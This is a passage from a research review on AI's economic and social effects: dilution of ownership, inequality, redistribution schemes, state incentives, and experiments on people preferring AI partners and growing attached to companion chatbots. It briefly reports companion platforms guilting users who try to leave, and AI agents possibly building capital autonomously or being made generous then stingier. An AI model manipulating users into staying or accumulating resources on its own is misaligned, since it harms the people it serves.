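Millidge adds that established owners' share shrinks even if newcomers get very little of the new value. If newcomers get 1% of it in each round of growth, the original owners hold half of everything after 69 rounds. If newcomers get half, which he thinks is closer to present conditions, the original owners hold less than 1% after seven rounds.

Differences in growth rates have the same effect. Suppose a family's wealth grows by 3% a year in an economy that grows by 20%. After 20 years the family has 1.03^20, or 1.8 times, what it began with, and the economy is 38 times as large. The family's share of the economy has fallen to

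(1.03 / 1.20)^20 ≈ 0.047,

or about 5% of what it was. For most purposes the family is nearly twice as rich. But if land prices rise in line with the economy, its wealth will buy only a twentieth as much land. Relative decline could therefore become absolute for anything that machines cannot make more of.

Both sides may be right, because some owners can lose their wealth while humanity as a whole keeps its share. The aristocrats lost their position to other people, so humanity's share did not change. AI systems could dilute that share only by owning things, and no country now lets a program hold property in its own name. Millidge assumes that independent AI agents would build up capital of their own, but he sees little direct economic incentive to create them and thinks they would more probably arise through mistakes, hostile acts or a slow extension of autonomy. His argument therefore gives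 existing owners good reason to worry, but humans as a whole could lose ownership only if the law changed or people stopped enforcing it. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar question about Trammell and Patel's assumption that people will go on owning the capital.

Ownership may also give people less control than it seems to. Shareholders already struggle to direct managers who know the business better and care about it more. Millidge expects this problem to get much worse when the managers are AI systems that think faster than the shareholders do. He still expects most people to live much better than they do today for decades or even centuries, and thinks their political power would outlast their economic power.

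Many people have nothing to dilute. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their homes, and a modest house is of no use in building robots. US income before redistribution has a Gini index of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push it to about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

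They also think the gap would keep growing. Rich people save more and can get better returns, partly because many fast-growing firms stay private. In the past, saving by the rich eventually lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which limited inequality. If machines can run without workers, this would no longer happen. Property would then protect only those who already had plenty of it, unless governments redistributed it.

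### Basic income, state funds and shares for everyone

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the machines that produce their income.

| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners | The owners stop giving |
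| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | Private owners, under the state's taxes and laws | A later government cuts the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | The state, as a shareholder | Rulers keep the income or misuse the votes |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Citizens, as shareholders | People sell their shares, or managers ignore them |
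| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can stop particular machines | Citizens, directly | Accidents, sabotage or blackmail |

The last of these is deliberately extreme. It imitates a strike by letting people withhold their machines when they can no longer withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho don't conclude that more control is always better. A state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders acting separately. People could also use a basic income to buy shares, though many might not save enough or see the danger of leaving control to a few.

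There could be enough money to support people whose work is not needed. In the CES example with an elasticity of 2, capital earns about 18 times the economy's original output. A fund that owned a fifth of the capital could pay every citizen more than three and a half times the original average income, though replacing worn-out machines might take a large part of that.

It is harder to get hold of the capital or its income. A tax on wages raises little once wages are small. With a labour share of 13%, even a 100% tax on wages would raise only 13% of output. Albrecht's main policy objection applies to taxes on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, a tax leads them to save less, so firms have fewer machines and wages fall. This is a good reason for caution while most people still live on wages, but it matters less as wages shrink, because people have less wage income to lose.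 Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, but favour it anyway as nearly the only way to limit inequality.

They worry more about capital moving abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At 100%, this would take a year or less. A tax on land would avoid this problem, since landlords can't move land, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income at present.

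Other researchers look for something easier to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. The best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a surcharge on each unit of text or other data that an AI model processes for a final customer. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries that import all their AI could still raise revenue. Under all these schemes, people still depend on a government to keep collecting the money and paying it out.

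### Would a state look after people it did not need?

"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Wiblin. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly warns that AI that replaced labour would give powerful people less incentive to care about everyone else. In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the theory that natural wealth can leave a country worse governed.

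The best available comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He suggested that oil money let their governments keep taxes low, buy off discontent and pay for strong security forces.

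A state can become less democratic without neglecting its citizens. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies generally live comfortably but have little say in government, which is close to relative disempowerment. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their states have no incentive to look after them. They don't test this claim, and it is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries.

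The Gulf states also suggest that being needed is not enough to protect people. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, close to nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do most of the work, but many have few rights. The economy could more easily do without the citizens' work, yet citizens receive generous benefits. Legal status seems to protect people there more than usefulness does, at least while the oil money lasts.

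Another weakness of Ross's kind of comparison is that countries with oil might have been undemocratic even without it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead compared each country with its own past, using records that in some cases went back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and some of their tests suggested that countries became less so.

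Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profits. If that is right, the harm comes from money that reaches rulers without first going to citizens. A state fund that collected AI profits would then be riskier than shares in citizens' own names, even if both paid the same income.

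Norway shows that a government can receive large oil revenues and still serve its people. But it was an established democracy before it found oil, and ordinary taxes still pay for most of its public spending. Its example supports building strong institutions before the money arrives, but we can learn little from it about a state that needed hardly any of its citizens as workers or soldiers.

Pensioners are the other common counterexample. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country supports large groups who do little paid work, above all the elderly. They think such support could continue indefinitely. Rich citizens each pay tax today partly because the others support a legal system that would punish them if they didn't. Owners of robots could keep up the same arrangement, though Trammell and Ho admit that a shock could upset it. Workers also have reason to vote for pensions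 because they expect to grow old, but owners of robots would have little reason to expect to become poor.

Trammell and Patel argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and that people could design a system in which citizens kept enough destructive power to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym, which replaced some of the exercise that people used to get at work. But a person can join a gym without anybody's permission, while a ruler with a loyal robot army, a possibility they raise themselves, would have every reason to deny citizens this power. The Oxford economist Carvalho puts more weight on competition policy and changes to political institutions, and warns that without suitable measures inequality would far exceed anything people have experienced.

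### What the figures for 2026 show

Pay and benefits for employees made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. A separate official measure put labor's share at 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The two figures differ mainly because the second excludes government and farms and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working.

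Both are well below the roughly 60% that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century. Different definitions explain part of the gap, but the share has also been falling for decades. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI. The record low is therefore consistent with the start of what the models describe, but it does not confirm them.

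Employment among young people should be a more sensitive measure, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen further in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no drop in total headcount. According to a November report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found little sign that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring had also declined in jobs with little exposure to AI. The American and French results are consistent with AI reducing entry-level hiring in some careers. The Canadian result suggests that at least part of the decline has another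 cause.

If the competition argument is right, people will also stop investing in human skills before machines have fully replaced them, as with the freight company that no longer trains dispatchers. Mathematics is an early test. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Nearly all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, so that release cannot explain the change.

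This fits the prediction, and it happened quickly. But people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer, and those who say they might leave may not do so. Those who do leave may also use their training in other work. The survey would be stronger evidence if applications to doctoral programmes fell over the next few years, or if universities cut places.

### What data would settle the matter

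The most useful evidence on wages would come from firms that add a great deal of AI. If the labour share fell in those firms as they bought more computing, but not in similar firms that bought little, the elasticity would probably be above 1. Rising wages alone would not rule out a later collapse, because wages also rise at first in the scenarios that end in one. A better warning sign would be falling pay in occupations where machines already do most of the tasks but people are still essential for the rest. Korinek and Suh's model predicts that workers will become too plentiful in those occupations.

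Regular figures on who owns AI companies and data centres, including private firms, would help settle the dispute over property. If the poorer half of households held a growing share, directly or through public funds, the future Davidson describes would look safer for ordinary people as well as for the rich. If new firms kept taking most of the gains but still had human owners, Millidge would be right about old fortunes but wrong about humanity as a whole. His larger claim, about humanity, would gain support if courts or parliaments let AI systems own property, or if companies appeared whose profits no person could claim.

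Researchers could study how states behave as taxes on work become a smaller share of government revenue, comparing each country with its own past, as Haber and Menaldo did. Cuts to schooling and health care, or new limits on voting and protest, would support the intelligence curse if they followed the change in revenue and did not also occur in countries that still relied on workers. Oil states can provide only part of this evidence because they still need workers, even if many come from abroad. Countries that needed almost no human labour would provide the decisive evidence, but by the time they existed, their citizens might have few means left to act on it.

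## Do people come to prefer artificial agents to people?

Several of the arguments so far depend on how much people want to deal with other people. A lasting preference for human service, for example, could keep some cautious companies in business and support people's wages. If that preference fades as people get used to machines, those companies and workers lose that protection, and machines could take over friendship and advice as well as paid work.

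Researchers measure preference in three ways, and the results often disagree. They can ask people what they want, or have them choose between options labelled "human" and "AI". They can hide the source and ask people to rate what they received. Or they can let people deal with both humans and AIs many times and see which they end up choosing. A patient might ask for a human counsellor, rate a chatbot's unlabelled reply above the counsellor's, and six months later turn to the chatbot first. Replacement depends mostly on the choices people make after long experience, which are also the hardest to study.

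### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people tie their pay to forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. The effect was weaker among experienced forecasters and when people had to choose between the algorithm's judgement and their own.

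These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the 2015 experiments tested whether people forgive errors they see a machine make, whereas Logg and her colleagues mostly studied advice from a source whose record people had not seen. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) summarises a later meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues of 163 studies, which found that people favour AI only when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Appreciation was also weaker when researchers measured what people did and not just their attitudes.

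*A race to belief* (2025) supports the idea that people's preference between AI and humans depends on the task. It models a decision as evidence that builds up until a person chooses an option. On factual questions, the evidence built up quickly in favour of AI (a rate of −1.26, where negative numbers favour AI). On social questions, it built up more slowly in favour of humans (0.70). Participants started close to neutral, so they didn't seem to have a general bias for or against machines.

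### Choosing a partner for money

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied what happens when people and bots compete for the same partners. They recruited 975 people in Britain and the United States for three experiments. In each mixed group, five people were selectors, and the ten candidates they could choose from were five people and five bots. The bots ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They received the rules and an invented persona, but no advice on how to play. Each round went as follows:

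1. A selector received 10 points and met two candidates at random.
2. The selector sent both candidates the same question, often about how many points they would give back, and each replied.
3. The selector either kept the points or invested them in one candidate, which tripled them to 30.
4. The chosen candidate returned some of the 30 points and kept the rest.
5. All three saw the outcome and moved on to new partners. Everyone was anonymous, so no candidate could build a personal reputation.

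The bots were much better partners. In the first experiment they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for people. Their returns also varied less, and they kept their promises more reliably. A selector who invested in a bot nearly doubled her money, while one who invested in a person barely made a profit.

Selectors in that experiment did not know which candidates were bots, and they chose people slightly more often. They could have identified the bots by the length of their messages, which were about two and a half times as long as people's. Picking the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. But selectors did not connect a message's style with its sender's generosity. They expected about 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, so they gave people credit for the bots' generosity and blamed bots for people's meanness.

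In the second experiment, some groups saw icons that marked each candidate as human or bot. The third repeated this design with 18 rounds instead of 10. The table gives the main results. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread in the data, here the spread between groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Experiment | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Effect size |
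|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, bots hidden | All | 41% | 45% | 0.24 towards people (could be chance) |
| Second, bots disclosed | First two | 36% | 53% | 0.59 towards people |
| Second, bots disclosed | Second half | 54% | 39% | 0.57 towards bots |
| Third, bots hidden | Second half | 50% | 41% | 0.80 towards bots |

When icons identified the bots, selectors avoided them at first, even though they did not expect bots to return less than people. This suggests that they simply preferred to deal with a human. But the icons also let selectors learn about each kind of partner separately, and within ten rounds the preference had reversed. The third experiment confirmed the reversal. In that experiment, bots also pulled ahead when they were not identified, but selectors in those groups who gave up on people tended to keep their points instead of seeking out bots.

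The bots won by a modest margin. With five bots among ten candidates, 35 of the 45 possible pairs include at least one bot, so a selector who chose a bot whenever possible would have chosen one in about 78% of rounds. The actual figure was 54%, and selectors still chose people about 40% of the time late in the longer game. Each result comes from only 15 groups, and the reversal in the second experiment barely reached statistical significance.

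Human candidates hardly tried to compete. In the second experiment they gave back less as the game went on, which made up for being chosen less often. If they had all returned more, the reputation of humans would have improved, but because they were anonymous, each did better by keeping the money. Outside the laboratory, a builder can become known for honesty, so the design removed one of people's main defences against such competition. The bots also lost nothing by being generous, because they had no use for points. A company would have good reason to make its agent keep more of the 30.

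### Comfort from a person and comfort from a machine

Unlike an investor counting the points returned, someone who wants sympathy may also care who gives it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies of this. In the first three, participants imagined an event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They chose a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale. In the fourth, participants described events from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them.

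| Study | Participants | Chose the human | Effect size of that preference (partial η²) | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined events | 152 | 57% | 0.16 | 0.9 points |
| 2. Imagined events, students | 196 | 58% | 0.30 | 0.8 points |
| 3. Imagined events, selected human writers | 195 | 62% | 0.34 | 0.2 points |
| 4. Participants' own events | 148 | 58% | 0.10 | 0.3 points |

(Partial η² runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large.)

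People chose humans more often but gave AI replies higher ratings. In the first two studies, five undergraduate assistants wrote 40 human replies each, and these were easy to beat. In the third study, the writers were crisis responders and other people whose replies had already earned high ratings. There the AI's lead in ratings almost disappeared, and participants preferred humans most strongly. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so they may have picked AI for the events that it handled well.

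The preference for humans was consistent, but participants still chose AI about 40% of the time, even though many people expect machines to be worst at giving comfort. Depending on the study, between 11% and 26% of participants chose AI most of the time. If real customers divided in the same way, people who comfort others for a living would lose a lot of work to AI, even though most customers did not prefer it.

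The label explains part of the gap between ratings and choices. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025), people found the same reply more supportive when they believed a human had written it. The study included nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*. This preference need not be a mistake. A clumsy birthday card from a friend can mean more than a well-written one from a company, because the friend took the trouble to send it.

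Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues, however, thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. They may have judged the text as if a person had written it, or they may not have considered that a machine makes no effort. Either way, a human reply is less appealing if it looks careless.

### Closeness to a stranger who may not exist

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied how friendship begins. Their 492 participants, all students aged 18 to 35, took turns answering personal questions with an unseen partner. Some questions were small talk, and others were "deep talk", about subjects such as a most treasured memory. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, a Google model, which had invented six students and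 answered for them. Afterwards participants picked one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner, from 1 (barely) to 9 (very).

When all participants believed their partner was human, deep talk with the AI produced more closeness than deep talk with a person (4.48 against 3.85). The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in closeness (partial η² = 0.03), and small talk produced no clear difference. The AI's fictional students used more words about themselves, their feelings and their relationships than the real students did, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The real students had written for a stranger in the same room who would later read their answers, so they, unlike the AI's characters, had a reason to withhold private information.

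Participants who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner than those who believed they were talking to a person (3.72 against 4.17), and wrote answers about 8% shorter. Both differences appeared whether their partner's answers came from a person or from the AI. Participants who believed their partner was an AI still grew about one point closer during the conversation. The paper's full title says that AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", but the test for whether the label affected AI and human answers differently was not significant (*p* = 0.155). The result shows that an AI label reduces closeness, but not that it removes the AI's advantage.

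### Partners that people exploit

People can think well of a machine and still treat it badly. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 participants played ten rounds, exchanging messages with a new partner before each one. Some played with people, and the rest with AI agents that were selfish, fair or always cooperative.

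Participants rated the always-cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likeable than humans, but cooperated with them less than with humans (*d* = −0.52) and broke more promises to them. The fair agents sometimes broke promises, and participants cooperated with them about as much as with other people. The main results were the same when participants did not know whether their partner was a human or a machine. So people exploited the always-cooperative agents partly because they were unconditionally kind, and not only because they were machines.

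In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, 234 people played longer games, most of them against GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Without any chat, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds, and about 40% of them seemed to follow a rule of always defecting. The AI almost never defected first but usually retaliated. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points a round, mutual defection paid 17, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 37. The expected earnings from a game were therefore

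cooperating throughout: 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150

always defecting: 37 + 17 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 105.

Players who constantly defected against a partner that retaliates earned nearly a third less than they could have. Their defection looks more like distrust or confusion than clever exploitation. It also declined with practice, as both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds over the first three games and 52% over the last three.

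A single chat before each game raised participants' cooperation to 84%, and constant defection disappeared. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a person. They tended to reciprocate a human's moves but to cooperate with the AI whatever it did. Anwar and Georgalos did not have people play each other without chat, so we can't conclude from the 49% cooperation rate without chat that people treat silent machines worse than silent humans.

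Other experiments do find such a difference. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games when an AI decided for the other side. In an earlier version, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 62% trusted an AI with their money and 73% trusted a human. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, writes that people who did not know whether an AI was deciding behaved normally and often handed their own decisions to an AI, so many people are apparently willing to have an AI deal with others even though they dislike dealing with one themselves.

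Exploitation suggests that many people don't regard machines as equals to whom they owe loyalty, but it is weaker evidence against replacement than it first appears. A partner that never takes revenge is convenient, and a person who feels little guilt about using it has a reason to come back. In the investment game, selectors came to choose bots because the bots gave away so much.

### A shared shorthand

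Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether people and language models develop a shorthand together, as old friends and colleagues do. One partner described an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other had to pick it out from a grid. The partners swapped roles over 50 turns, and each of ten figures came up five times. The first experiment had 109 human participants, and the AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.

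| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and an AI | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |
| Two copies of the AI | 56% | 99% | 56 |

People soon settled on names for the pictures, such as "the ice skater". The AI usually listed triangles and angles instead, and often ignored the names that its human partner suggested. Mixed pairs of a person and an AI improved slowly. In a second experiment, the researchers told the AI to use short comparisons, as people do. Its messages became as brief as human ones, and 59% of its partners took it for a person, but mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and models see different things in the same picture.

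This gives people an advantage wherever work or friendship depends on quick mutual understanding, at least over 50 turns with that model. But it might not protect people as a group, because two copies of the AI understood each other better than two people did. A company that replaced one member of a close team might regret it, then find that it could fix the problem by replacing the others too.

### Attachment that outlasts enjoyment

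People might also stay with artificial partners because they have become attached. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials of this with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had only one conversation. No one talked to a human partner, so the trials show what makes people attached to AI but not whether they would choose it over a person.

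The researchers worked with Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. They found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking talk, including humour, professed feelings and personal confidences. They could adjust the model's warmth on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (extremely warm) by adding or subtracting set amounts of that pattern.

The warmer, relationship-seeking versions lost much of their extra appeal over the month, even as users grew more attached to them. On a 100-point scale, people rated them 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They also became about 6 points more interested in having AI companions in future, though the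 month brought no discernible benefit to their psychological health.

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and one can increase without the other, as happens in some addictions. In this trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects. The four-week trial was too short to tell whether the pattern would turn into dependence.

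Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. The goodbyes are therefore weaker evidence for an effect of warmth than the questionnaires are.

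A moderate level of warmth, around +0.5, was most effective, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.28. After a month, users of warmer versions were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious, a change that did not appear after one conversation. Barnett and Roger disagreed about when AI systems should receive property rights. If companionship changes public opinion on AI consciousness, voters may decide when to grant those rights before anyone has good evidence about what the systems feel.

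### Which explanations researchers have tested

The best-supported explanation is that people learn which partner serves them better. Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned groups to see the icons or not, so disclosure must have caused the difference in what selectors learned. They cannot determine which of the bots' qualities mattered most, because the same bots were generous, consistent and talkative.

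Constant availability is a common explanation for the appeal of AI companions. The closest test of this explanation found evidence against it. Participants in the empathy experiments were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. But this result may not apply to someone in distress at night with nobody to call, who needs a reply more urgently than a volunteer in a study.

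None of these experiments isolated the effect of patience, meaning tolerance for hearing the same complaint over and over. This would be easy to test by giving people partners who differ only in how soon they tire of a subject.

In Kleinert and colleagues' data, participants who believed that their partner was an AI revealed no more about themselves than those who believed it was human, and they wrote less. This is some evidence against the idea that people are more open with a machine because it will not reject them or gossip. Participants did reveal slightly more when the partner really was an AI, but only in conversations where they thought it was a person, so feeling safer with a machine can't be the reason. The evidence is limited because the questions were mild, and people who would tell a stranger their favourite memory may still hide debts or an affair.

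Attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers, offers a broader account. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes how Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, applies it to AI. He looks for four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close to the companion, distress at separation, turning to it for comfort, and drawing enough security from it to face the world. He finds some evidence of each, and thinks that easy access and steady affirmation could make AI companions unusually strong objects of attachment. In one study, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. But those users had chosen the app, and may already have had fewer close relationships. Kirk and colleagues provide stronger evidence on distress at separation,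 because they assigned the AI's warmth at random.

Companies can also encourage attachment on purpose. The same article reports an audit of five companion platforms, all of which put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty. Some of the apparent preference for machines may therefore result from sales techniques.

People may also turn to AI because they are disappointed with other people. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who distrust the humans available to them transfer their trust to AI. The study examines which factors predict that someone will choose AI, so it cannot establish that distrust causes the choice. If distrust does cause it, AI would spread fastest where people already get on badly, and good human institutions would offer some protection.

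### From small groups to whole societies

In all these experiments, the supply of people stayed the same whatever participants chose. For example, all five human candidates in the investment game were still available in the last round. In real life, a helpline that lost callers to chatbots might also lose volunteers, and callers who still wanted a person would wait longer or find nobody. AI use could then rise year after year even if people's preferences didn't change. Scarcity could also have the opposite effect, if human attention became a luxury that people were proud to give and receive.

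Customers often don't get to choose. An insurance company decides whether a person or an AI answers its phone, and if it offers only AI, a 60% preference for humans makes no difference unless customers are willing to leave. The preference also depends on people knowing whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose AI in some settings, but where disclosure fails, people may treat humans and AI alike, as selectors did in the first investment experiment.

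Nearly all the comparisons are between an AI and a stranger. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) instead compares an AI with a romantic partner. People were far more willing to take financial advice from their partner than from an AI, but giving the AI simple human touches closed the gap. Trusting an AI's advice is still very different from giving up a marriage for one. In the year before the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of participants in the main study had used AI for company or emotional support, and 4% did so daily. These figures don't measure how many would otherwise have turned to a friend and how many would have talked to nobody.

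Results from one country may not hold in another. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI as much as with humans, while the Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, treats cooperation as a property of the whole system of people, machines, norms and incentives. On that view, a society could change how its members treat machines by changing its rules, without changing the machines.

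Researchers keep a model fixed during an experiment, but companies keep adjusting theirs to attract and keep users. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. A company could also let its agents win people's trust by being generous, then make them less generous once the human alternatives were gone.

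A better test would randomly assign whole communities instead of individuals. Researchers could offer a good AI companion to everyone in some towns but not in others, and record over several years how often neighbours still asked one another for help. This would still miss the effect on children who had never known life without AI companions.

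## Could AI companions lower births enough to matter?

A child who grows up with an AI companion might later see less reason to look for a partner or have children. If enough people had fewer children as a result, the human population could shrink even if people kept their jobs and votes. For this to happen, many people would have to use AI companions, the companions would have to displace human relationships, the loss of relationships would have to reduce births, and the decline in births would have to go uncorrected. Researchers have good evidence that many people use AI companions, but much weaker evidence for the other three conditions.

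### Who uses AI companions

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship vary because surveys count different things. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports that nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 in an American and British survey had some experience using them this way. But under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group had a higher figure. Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) reports that 26–30% of adults in a year-long survey in four English-speaking countries had recently used a chatbot socially. That figure includes people who had only asked for advice about life decisions, and average use did not change significantly during the year.

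*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Only 12% said they used it mainly for companionship, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", and 12% described it in romantic terms. Single people were slightly less likely than others to say they mainly wanted companionship. This suggests that many users already have partners, and for them a companion would have to weaken an existing relationship to affect births.

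### Do companions displace people?

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) publicised the Character.AI research in August. It describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to AI, see even less of other people and become lonelier. The research cannot establish that this happens, because Zhang and colleagues surveyed each user only once and so cannot tell whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Users with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but network size, age, gender and a few other traits together explained only about 3% of the variation in who did so.

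People who mainly wanted companionship from chatbots had lower well-being, by 0.48 on a standardised scale, a moderate difference. The gap was larger among heavy users and those who confided most. But Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship changed the link between a small social network and low well-being.

Surveys that follow people over time give better evidence about whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 people four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. The second result depends on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected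 still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and an unmeasured factor could have raised both loneliness and chatbot use.

Randomised trials can rule out that problem, and so far they show little displacement. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students were assigned to text a randomly chosen student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal every day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' and eased bad moods, but they reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

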